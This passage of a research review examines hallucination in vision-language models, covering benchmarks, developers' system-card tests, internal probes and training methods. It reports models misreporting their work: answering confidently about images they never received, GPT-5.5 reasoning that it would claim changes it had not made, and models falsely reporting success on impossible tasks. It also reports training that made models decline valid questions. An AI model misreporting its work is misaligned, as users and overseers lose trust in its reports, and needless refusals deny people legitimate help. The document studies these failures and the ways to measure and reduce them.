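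The third answer is odd because it challenges a true premise. A model that relies on expectation can therefore reject a user's true premise as well as accept a false one.

### Sorting errors by cause

*HallusionBench*, from 2024, tries to work out the cause of each error. It has 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, of which people edited 181. Some questions are about the picture itself, such as whether two lines are the same length. Others have an answer that a model might know already, such as which country won the most gold medals at an Olympics, and the benchmark asks these both with a picture and without one. A comparison of the answers then determines the label:

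- **Language hallucination:** The model gives a definite but wrong answer without a picture. The label also applies if it answers correctly for the original picture, or without one, and then repeats that answer for an edited picture that contradicts it.
- **Visual illusion:** The model misreads a picture, and the comparison doesn't point to memory as the source of its answer.
- **Mixed or uncertain:** The answers don't clearly fit either explanation.

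In one example, GPT-4V correctly answered that two yellow lines in a well-known illusion were the same length. It gave the same answer after an editor lengthened one of them, and explained that this was an optical illusion. The explanation makes it likely that the model was repeating what it had learned about the illusion.

The rule is less reliable when there is no such explanation. If an edit changes the right answer from yes to no, a model that is right about the original and wrong about the edited picture has normally said "yes" both times. The rule attributes the error to language, but a model that couldn't see the difference between the pictures would give the same two answers. Asking for a number gives more information because there are several ways to be wrong. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) uses this by recording both the visually correct answer and the expected one for each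 altered image.

GPT-4V had the best score in the 2024 results, answering 31.4% of questions correctly for every version of the picture, compared with 15.6% for random answers. The benchmark classed 21.9% of GPT-4V's failures as language hallucination, 46.2% as visual illusion and 32.0% as mixed or uncertain. Given the problem with the rule, these shares are a rough guide at best.

Newer models do much better on some classic illusions. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) recreated ten types of illusion that psychologists had shown to 256 people. Chen measured how much more often viewers erred when the surroundings were misleading than when they were helpful. This effect was 1% as large for Claude Opus 5.5 as for people, 8% as large for GPT-6 Sol and 20% as large for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

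These models had also learned how the illusions affect people. When Chen asked them to estimate how people would answer, their estimates reproduced 65% to 85% of the human effect. Gemini's own errors rose from 20% to 84% of the human effect when the prompt told it to answer as a young adult, so a few words could make it give answers that its normal reading of the picture didn't support. But a question such as "Which red line is longer?" doesn't allow the textbook answer that the lines are equal, so low scores here don't show that the models have stopped giving textbook answers when a question allows them.

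*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) varies the possible causes of error in advance. Its five tasks are recognizing objects, attributes, sentiment and positions, and counting. The questions come in four modes. One uses an ordinary image and question, two add specious or incorrect text, and the last uses 750 generated images that defy common sense. If a model does well in the ordinary mode and badly when the text is incorrect, the text is the likely cause. VTK-Bench, by contrast, combines these conflicts in a single item.

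In an older comparison by Vo and colleagues, GPT-4o scored highest on the images that defy common sense, at 81.2%. They criticize the wording of questions about such images because it can itself suggest the usual answer. One question is whether a mouse is smaller than a cat, for a picture in which the mouse is larger. A model that answers "yes" may be relying on what it expects or agreeing with the question, so VLMBias mainly uses questions that call for a number.

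HaloQuest's categories describe what a good response would be, so annotators can assign them before any model has answered. But two models can fail the same question for different reasons, so causes have to be identified for each model's errors. A developer who knows only that a model fails visually challenging questions can't tell whether it needs a better encoder or training that makes it rely less on the usual answer. Knowing only that the errors come from expectation doesn't settle whether the model should correct the user, decline or give a number.

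*HallusionBench* also has no label for deference, where a model goes along with a question even though it has noticed that the premise is false. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus noticed that a license plate was missing but still gave the plate's position. The two main causes of error in *HallusionBench* both assume that the model believes its answer.

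## What OpenAI and Anthropic measure in their own models

AI companies also test their own models for some of these failures and publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's training, tests and risks. OpenAI has tested whether its models answer questions about images they never received, and Anthropic scores its models on how they handle false premises and missing context.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

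For its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI tested models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the images removed. A model might be asked how many lines a chart contains, for example, without being given a chart. OpenAI classified 87% of responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), gives the o3 figure as 86.7% and describes these responses as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

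The test resembles the Mirage study's, but OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on such situations. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as no network access. In others, the web browser returned only error codes, or the user's request lacked something important, such as an image.

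GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark of underspecified, ill-posed or unanswerable questions. It failed to recognize 47% of the questions it should have declined, down from 56% for o3. On the missing images, the failure rate fell from 87% to 9%.

GPT-5 may have learned to detect the kinds of gaps it was trained on without getting much better at detecting others. AbstentionBench may also be harder, because a model has to work out what is wrong with each question, while a missing image should be obvious. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models declined answerable questions, so part of the gain could come from declining more questions in general. OpenAI presents AbstentionBench as a test of false premises, although its underspecified questions are closer to insufficient context.

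### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December card for GPT-5.2, includes the missing-image test again. The table combines its results with those from August, and lower figures are better.

| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tool | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2, lenient format | 54% | 9% | 26% |
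| GPT-5.2, strict format | 89% | 9% | 26% |

The output format is relevant only to the missing-image test, where some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer," that left no room to point out that the image was missing. OpenAI says these prompts partly explain the higher rate, because GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer.

The format can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2 also answered 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. A strict format also doesn't force a model to answer, since GPT-5.1 answered 34% of the time with both formats. But giving models a way to report the problem seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues offered "no image was provided" as an option, GPT-5.4 chose it every time.

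The apparent jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is less certain. In August, OpenAI counted responses it classified as deceptive, but in the December card it describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer. A reply such as "I can't see the chart, but these usually have two lines" attempts an answer but isn't deceptive.

GPT-5.2 did worse on missing images, but OpenAI found that its overall rate of deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Both results can hold because missing images are probably rare. If one conversation in a thousand involved a failed upload, a model that went from answering 34% of those to answering 89% would raise its overall deception rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. A measure based on typical conversations could miss a large change in how a model handles missing images.

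OpenAI has since relied more on that sort of measure. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply and labeled the results automatically. It used a similar method for the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and found that some rates were higher than GPT-5.4's and others were lower. Fabricated facts seemed more common, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms.

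A search found no missing-image results in any OpenAI card after December 2025. The cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra don't list CharXiv among their references.

The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI checks whether the model admits this in its final reply. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to admit it 1.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.8% of the time.

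GPT-6 Astra may not be as good at noticing missing images as it is at noticing broken tools. Han and colleagues found that it acknowledged missing images only 48% of the time, though by a stricter standard. A broken tool may also be easier to notice, because a model that tries to search can discover that the tool doesn't work, whereas it can answer a question about a chart without ever trying to look at one.

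### Deception or hallucination

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. The cards measure hallucination separately, mainly as factual errors. But in a section headed "Deception," OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as more willing to "hallucinate answers" when images are missing.

The behavior can reasonably be called deception. "The chart shows four lines" implies that the model looked at a chart when it did not, which gives the user a false belief about how the model got its answer. OpenAI also suggests that models can learn this behavior from reinforcement learning, in which they try different responses and receive rewards for successful ones. A model that sounds certain may fool an imperfect grader and earn a high reward, even if its own reasoning expressed doubt.

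The objection is that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected that the image was missing. Suppose two models both reply "four lines." The first noted in its reasoning that there was no chart but answered anyway. The second model's reasoning never addresses whether there was a chart and describes four lines as if they were in view. The first reply clearly misrepresents the model's reasoning, while the second matches reasoning that is itself ungrounded.

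Both replies are hallucinations as defined so far, because nothing the models received supports them. Calling a reply "deception" also makes a claim about what the model had registered, which requires further evidence. So it seems better to use "hallucination" for the behavior in general and "deception" for cases where the model's reasoning contradicts its reply. The missing-image test counts both together.

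OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.2's results suggests that some of them were deception in this narrower sense, because a model can face a conflict between obeying the format and declining to answer only if it has noticed a reason to decline. The figures partly support this. GPT-5.2 declined to answer 46% of the time with a lenient format and 11% with a strict one, while GPT-5.1 declined equally often with both, which suggests that the two sets of questions are about equally difficult. For roughly a third of the questions, GPT-5.2 might therefore have noticed the missing image but answered because of the format. Alternatively, the demand for a single number could have made it less likely to check for an image at all.

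A model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. In tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the requested changes. This is deception even in the narrower sense. GPT-5.6 Sol more often recognized that its tools weren't working, but treated the failure as temporary or planned to be open about it. Its final reply could still present unverified work as finished, which someone who read only the reasoning wouldn't have expected.

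These were coding and tool tasks, so they don't show how often models knowingly describe missing images. The right remedy depends on whether a model needs to learn to check for an image or has already noticed that it's missing and needs to learn to report that.

### Anthropic's separate scores

Anthropic gives its models separate scores for rejecting false premises, noticing missing context and being accurate about tools. The tool score covers both claiming to have a tool that isn't available and claiming to lack one that is. OpenAI's broken-search test covers only the first error, so a model could pass it by always saying that its tools don't work.

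Secondary reports give these scores for two of Anthropic's models:

| Model | False premises | Missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.2% | 91.8% |

These figures need more caution than OpenAI's because they don't come directly from Anthropic. Both models are also older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores may not reflect how Anthropic's current models perform.

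If the figures are right, both models failed about three times as often on false premises as on missing context. The closed models in HaloQuest also failed more often on false premises. This could mean that false premises are harder to reject in general, but each test has its own questions, and either developer could have made one set harder than the other.

Anthropic's scores alone don't show whether its questions include images. This matters because false premises and missing context can also cause hallucinations in text. A user might ask why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect, or ask for a summary of a contract they forgot to attach. A model that explains the prize for relativity or summarizes the missing contract hasn't misread an image, so a better vision encoder wouldn't help.

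Missing context in text can also be less obvious than a missing attachment. OpenAI found that, in health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. This made its answers more precise when it already had enough information, but it was worse at asking for details that might be missing.

A text-only test would not cover the visual part of either problem. A model could know which work won Einstein his prize and still accept a false premise about a toaster next to the kettle, because rejecting it requires checking the image. It could notice every missing contract and still claim that there is milk in the closed fridge. A missing attachment is more like the missing images in OpenAI's test than like a photograph that shows the fridge but not its contents. A text-only test also would not measure whether the model can count the mugs.

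### Tests that developers choose themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which tests to run, what counts as a failure and which results to publish. Some of the published results are unflattering, such as GPT-5.2's 88.8%, which OpenAI reported along with its explanation. But OpenAI's system cards don't include later results for the same test, so they don't show whether the company fixed the problem. Outsiders can remove the images from CharXiv and ask a newer model the same questions, but they can't repeat a measurement based on private ChatGPT conversations.

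The tests also leave out visual challenges. The "Vision" sections of the cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra measure whether a model responds safely to prohibited requests that include images, not whether it reads the images correctly. OpenAI does publish accuracy scores for questions about images, such as GPT-5's 84.2% on MMMU, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish confident errors from admissions that the model couldn't tell.

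Published figures can also be wrong or hard to compare. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out that one chart gave the model a coding deception rate of 50%. The system card gives 17%. In the main text of the GPT-6 Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate with the broken search tool is ten times GPT-6 Astra's, but the rates in a later appendix differ by a factor of almost 50. OpenAI had slightly updated the test in the meantime, which may explain the difference.

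Outside testers sometimes find problems that a company's own averages don't reveal. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

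## Do models register the problem, and can they be trained to act on it?

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it noticed a problem only if the model mentions the problem there. A model that reports milk in a closed fridge may have no internal trace of the shut door, or it may register that the answer isn't visible and answer anyway. With open models, researchers can try to tell these cases apart by examining the network's activations before it replies. They can then test whether training makes the reply depend on those activations.

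### Reading answerability from inside a model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. He and Chen built probes for VAD-R, their benchmark of unedited photographs. They gave 1,226 training questions, half of them unanswerable, to Qwen2.5-VL and recorded its activity just before it began each answer. The activity at each layer is a vector, h.

They averaged the vectors for the answerable questions and did the same for the unanswerable ones. The direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one is d, scaled to length one. A new question then gets the score

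z = (h − c) · d / σ

where c is the midpoint between the two averages and σ is the spread of the scores in training. A positive score suggests that the question is answerable. The model itself doesn't change.

He and Chen tested this on 326 other questions. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, a score based on the 7B version's activity was higher for the answerable one 94.7% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing would give 50%). Yet the same model declined only 18.5% of unanswerable questions when simply asked to answer.

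They also computed the direction from activity recorded while the model was judging whether questions were answerable. When they applied that direction to activity from ordinary answering, it still ranked 94.0% of pairs correctly for the 7B version and 90.0% for the 3B version, which declined just 13.3% of unanswerable questions. Much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions therefore seems to be present even when the model isn't asked to judge them.

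That doesn't show that the model represents the question as unanswerable. The probe learned from labeled examples, and it may track something that merely correlates with the label. For instance, the relevant detail is too small or unclear in about half of VAD-R's unanswerable questions, so activity that encodes only an object's small size would still let the probe score well. Another Qwen model also filtered the unanswerable questions, which may favor gaps that Qwen models represent clearly.

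### Turning the signal into a decision

He and Chen suspect that models answer anyway because their training mostly rewards answers. They first tried to strengthen the internal signal by training the 3B model so that its score during ordinary answering matched its score when judging. This raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline by only 0.7 percentage points over the same training without that step.

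Their main method, Rep2Act, directly trains the model to decide whether a question is answerable. The model has to write A (answerable) or U (unanswerable) before its reasoning and answer. One part of the training penalizes the model unless the correct letter scores higher than the other by a set margin. Another makes the correct explanation more probable after the correct letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway.

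At the moment of decision, Rep2Act combines the probability of the letter with that from a classifier that reads the internal activity:

P(answerable) = α × P(from activity) + (1 − α) × P(from letter)

The weight α is 0.5 for the 3B model and 0.15 for the 7B model. After training, the internal classifier added little. The 3B model's letter was right 86.3% of the time alone and 87.3% when combined with the classifier, while the 7B model's accuracy was the same either way. Training had apparently made the letter reflect most of the useful information.

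The next table shows the 3B model's final responses to the 300 test questions:

| Version of the 3B model | Declined unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3% | 100% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary training on detailed responses | 63.3% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Rep2Act | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.3% |

Correct decisions by the 7B model rose from 59.3% to 88.7%. Ordinary training on good examples accounts for about two thirds of the 3B model's gain, so closing much of the gap between signal and response requires no special method. But the 3B model also declined 20 of the 150 answerable questions, up from none before training. Scores on three standard tests of visual question answering fell by less than one point.

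A model that declines to answer should also give the right reason. An older method used a classifier to decide when the 3B model should decline, then began the reply with a fixed apology and let the original model supply the reason. The method was right about whether to decline 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its responses had correct content, compared with 30.0% for the original model. It often declined and then invented an explanation.

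### Whether an answer used the image

A model can also answer an answerable question without using the image. *Mirage Probes* looks for this behavior in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Because nobody can observe the behavior directly, the paper labels answers by comparing the model's responses with and without the image. An answer counts as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words both times, and as grounded if the model responds that it can't answer when the image is missing.

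The experiment rewords each question four times, then pairs a mirage-like answer with a grounded one about the same image, so that the probe doesn't learn which topics tend to produce mirages. On radiology questions, simple probes identified the mirage-like answer 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. On the other two benchmarks, the probes often beat this classifier by only a small margin, about one point for Ovis on one medical benchmark.

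A second type of probe uses the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. It was right up to 97% of the time, but it may mostly detect that one of the answers was a refusal, because the recorded activity covers the answers themselves and the labels depend on how the two answers compare. The labels also measure image use only indirectly. A model that looks at a yellow banana and calls it yellow would be labeled mirage-like if it also says "yellow" without the picture.

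*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026) describes a related tool from Los Alamos National Laboratory that scores how much a model relies on its own earlier words when it mentions an object.

Knowing that a model used the image doesn't settle whether it should have answered. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, tested this with 10,000 questions from UNK-VQA and InstructBLIP, an early model that also appears in the HaloQuest results. When they painted over the object that each question was about, the model's confidence in its original answer fell by an average of 14.3 percentage points. Covering a random area of the same size lowered it by only 2.6 points, so the model was clearly using the relevant part of the image.

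But the size of the fall predicted whether a question was answerable no better than chance (AUROC 50.04%). The kitchen photograph shows why this can happen. Covering the mugs would disturb an answer about how many there are as much as an answer about which company made them, though only the first question can be answered from the photograph.

The method found an object to cover in only 54.7% of the test questions. In the rest it covered nothing, so the fall was zero regardless of the right response. These zeros could hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

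### Signals that don't carry over well

Kim and colleagues also tried the model's confidence, the match between image and question, and several probes of internal activity. None did much better than chance, with AUROCs between 50% and 54%. A more flexible probe reached 77% on its training questions and 51% on new ones, so it had memorized examples without learning a general rule.

This seems to contradict the 94.7% that He and Chen found, but the experiments differ. InstructBLIP is an older model. Kim and colleagues probed the component that passes image information to the language model, and a representation of the question, whereas He and Chen found the clearest signal in the language model's later layers. Some UNK-VQA questions are unanswerable because they have several plausible answers, are hard to understand or require outside knowledge, while most VAD-R questions concern small or hidden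 details.

The questions probably explain part of the contradiction, because He and Chen's own method also did badly on UNK-VQA. After training mainly on VAD-R and VizWiz photographs, the 3B model told answerable from unanswerable questions only 55.4% of the time on UNK-VQA and 54.2% on TUBench, where guessing would give about 50%.

Results were better but uneven with TUBench's own prompts, which ask about answerability. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 71.8% on tables and from 54.5% to 60.2% on geometry, but fell from 71.4% to 68.2% on photographs. He and Chen point out that the average F1 score, 53.3%, is higher than GPT-4o's 52.2%. Both scores are below the roughly 65% that a model would get by calling every question unanswerable.

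Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, found a similar pattern with another technique, a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched for features that were more active when the model LLaVA-1.6 declined than when it answered. Their search data contained four kinds of unanswerable question: those with the wrong image, those about an absent object, those with a false premise, and those with no correct option.

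One feature separated unanswerable from answerable questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.8%. However, Hasanov and colleagues kept only the unanswerable questions that the model had correctly declined and the answerable ones it had answered correctly. The feature may therefore reflect the model's decision to decline rather than the missing evidence that should lead to it.

On new benchmarks, the features Hasanov and colleagues found worked best when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. They worked worst when the correct option was missing, even though the data used to find them included that kind of question. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal direction controls whether a model abstains. The other results fit this, since a signal that identifies one set of unanswerable questions well can be nearly useless on another.

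### Filling in the missing image

A completely missing image is the clearest case of insufficient context. Ahmed and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, think that the model then fills in a likely image. They write its answer as an average over the images it would expect with the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q)

Here v is a possible image, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that the question "Is there fluid around the lung?" comes with an X-ray that shows fluid in 95% of the training examples, and that the X-ray always settles the answer. The earlier formula for the training loss gives the first line below, and this average gives the second:

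Extra loss from ignoring the image: −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

Chance of "yes" with no image: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%

Training does little to make the model use the X-ray, and when the X-ray is missing, the model nearly always reports fluid.

The second line also shows a limit of the theory. A model that has only learned that "yes" is the usual answer to this question would also say "yes" 95% of the time, without anything like an imagined X-ray, so we can't tell from the averaged answer which process produced it.

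*Mirage Probes* proposes that models sometimes form an internal representation of a false image and sometimes answer from patterns in text. The evidence is indirect. Probes worked best on the radiology questions, where 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. *Mirage Probes* presents the idea as a hypothesis and did not test whether altering the supposed false image would change the answer.

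Ahmed and colleagues found that training on ordinary examples can make mirages more common. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions with a black rectangle or the wrong image, and it produced mirages 44.7% of the time. After further training on questions with the right images, the rate rose to 96.4%.

The theory predicts this, but answering style may explain much of it. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9% without any extra training. The extra training may have taught the model to give short answers, which leave no room to mention a problem with the image.

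### Training with missing and mismatched images

TIDE, the training method Ahmed and colleagues propose, has two stages. The first trains only the connector between the encoder and the language model, so that the representation of a question matches its own image better than other images. The second pairs each question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline otherwise. With 3,000 questions, this gives 12,000 examples.

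The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 45.0% to 72.6% after the first stage alone. Ahmed and colleagues also proved that adding a contrast between right and wrong images rules out a model that ignores images, but TIDE uses a different version of the contrast. When they trained with the version in the proof, mirages stayed near their original level.

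Ten models went through both stages, some of them more than once with different random seeds. The mirage rate fell in all 15 runs, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, it fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. Recognizing that a chest X-ray belongs to a different patient requires a close reading of the image, so this last error depends partly on perception.

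Training also increased needless refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of questions with the right image before training and 14.8% afterwards, with the four runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Ahmed and colleagues could shift the balance between needless refusals and mirages after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one run, needless refusals fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

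The same study includes a direct test of whether learning to decline in one situation helps in another. Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples, using only the second stage. The first three columns of figures show how often each version produced mirages:

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Needless refusals |
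|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images and wrong ones from the same field | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Right images, some with false premises | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |
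| All four types of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

A model trained to decline questions about black images still answered questions about wrong images as readily as before, so what a model learns from such training can be very narrow. Training on wrong images from the same field as the question helped with wrong images from other fields, but helped only slightly with black images.

The overall mirage rate was still 73.9% after training on false premises about valid images, and 77.3% after training on unanswerable questions about valid images. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that general practice in refusing doesn't remove mirages. But the practice may partly transfer, since both rates are well below the 96.4% that followed training on right images alone, which is arguably a fairer comparison than the original model. That comparison is less exact for the false-premise data, which came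 from a separate dataset.

Transfer across fields was much better. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of ten fields out of the training and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% of a model trained on all ten. The model could apply what it had learned about mismatched images to a new field, but the types of mismatch were ones it had practiced on.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the trained models on false premises as a separate category. On *HallusionBench*, which mixes altered pictures with questions that can lead a model to answer from memory, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference easily explained by chance. Learning to decline when an image was missing evidently did little to reduce errors about images that were present. The trained model did decline more often as valid images became blurrier, with the rate rising from 29.2%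 to 63.0%. That might be useful caution about missing detail, but they didn't check which of the blurred images were still clear enough to answer from.

### Training on all three kinds of question

Wang and colleagues used HaloQuest's 7,140 training questions to see whether they could reduce hallucination. They first trained four open models on VQA v2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs, and then on a mixture of VQA v2 and HaloQuest. The table compares each model before any of this training with the same model afterwards:

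| Model | False premise | Visually challenging | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 8B | 5.0% → 33.0% | 26.8% → 38.3% | 1.7% → 29.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl1 7B | 1.0% → 21.1% | 29.0% → 37.2% | 2.5% → 20.7% |
| MiniGPT4 7B | 13.2% → 23.8% | 26.5% → 32.2% | 15.7% → 25.6% |
| MiniGPT4 13B | 16.2% → 33.0% | 10.4% → 31.2% | 36.4% → 48.8% |

The ordinary questions in VQA v2 can't explain these gains. BLIP2 scored 10.9% overall without training, 11.2% after training on VQA v2 alone and 33.9% after HaloQuest was added. Wang and colleagues don't break down the VQA v2-only score by category, so HaloQuest's separate effect on each category is less certain.

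In three of the four models, the false-premise and insufficient-context scores rose by similar amounts, and by more than the score for visual challenges. We might expect this if the models mainly learned to object more often, which helps with the first two categories but not with visual tasks such as counting mugs. But the models were trained on all three categories at once, so each score could also have risen because of the training examples from its own category. Measuring transfer would require training a model on one category and testing it on the other two, which Wang and colleagues didn't do.

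They also didn't measure needless refusals. Two results suggest these weren't very common. Scores on the visually challenging questions, all of which have an answer, rose for every model. Accuracy on VQA v2 stayed the same or rose slightly (from 70.5% to 71.0% for BLIP2), and it should have dropped if the models had begun to decline many ordinary questions.

Training on HaloQuest also improved two models on POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object is present. When the absent objects were chosen at random, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% and MiniGPT4's from 72% to 80%. Rejecting a false premise often involves checking whether an object is present, so this is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond HaloQuest's questions.

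### Training on false premises alone

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on Judge Before Answer. The model first learned from worked examples of analyzing the premise before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for using the right format, reaching the right answer and reasoning well. A language model graded the reasoning to discourage correct verdicts backed by arguments that contradicted them.

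The share of correct verdicts rose from 75.9% to 79.5%, precision from 84.0% to 86.2%, and the share of accepted premises that were true from 70.9% to 74.9%. If half of the premises were false, as the earlier estimates assumed, the model caught 70% of false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly flagged about 11% of true ones, down from 12%. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from objecting more often, unlike much of the effect of the cautious prompts in HumbleBench.

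The gain is also small, about the size of the published margins of error. The same automated process produced the training and test questions, so the model may have learned the style of that process's swapped premises. Li and colleagues report no results for missing context or visual challenges. They also report none for the model after the first training stage alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed.

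### Adjusting a model while it runs

Hasanov and colleagues changed no weights. While LLaVA-1.6 was reading a prompt, they adjusted its activity at one layer:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A combines the three features most associated with declining to answer, and v_C combines the three most associated with answering. The strength of the adjustment is α. The gate g, between 0 and 1, is larger when the features for declining are already active, which should limit the effect on answerable questions.

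On UNK-VQA, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. Hasanov and colleagues don't separate needless refusals from wrong answers, so we don't know exactly how many answerable questions the model declined.

The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either one is low, rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. A far simpler method, making the "Unanswerable" option more likely by a fixed amount, reached 38.0% at its best setting. Although that setting was chosen in hindsight, the small gap suggests that much of the effect was a general shift towards declining to answer. Random features raised the mean only to 35.6%, so the choice of features mattered.

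MM-UPD pairs each unsolvable question with a solvable version, and the results show how much the effect depends on the kind of problem. The last three columns give the share of pairs in which the model got both versions right. The final column is for the best of six methods that reject answers when the model seems uncertain.

| Why the question is unsolvable | Declined, before | Declined, adjusted | Both right, before | Both right, adjusted | Both right, uncertainty method |
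|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 32.3% | 40.9% | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| The options don't fit the question | 65.3% | 77.4% | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The image doesn't fit the question | 78.1% | 84.6% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

Accuracy on the solvable versions fell by at most 1.2 points. The adjustment helped with all three kinds of question, but it beat the uncertainty methods only when the image didn't fit the question. It trailed them most when the correct option was missing. In those cases the image and question are compatible, and the model has to work out the answer and notice that it isn't among the options. Features linked to mismatches may be of little use for that, whereas low confidence in every option is a helpful clue.
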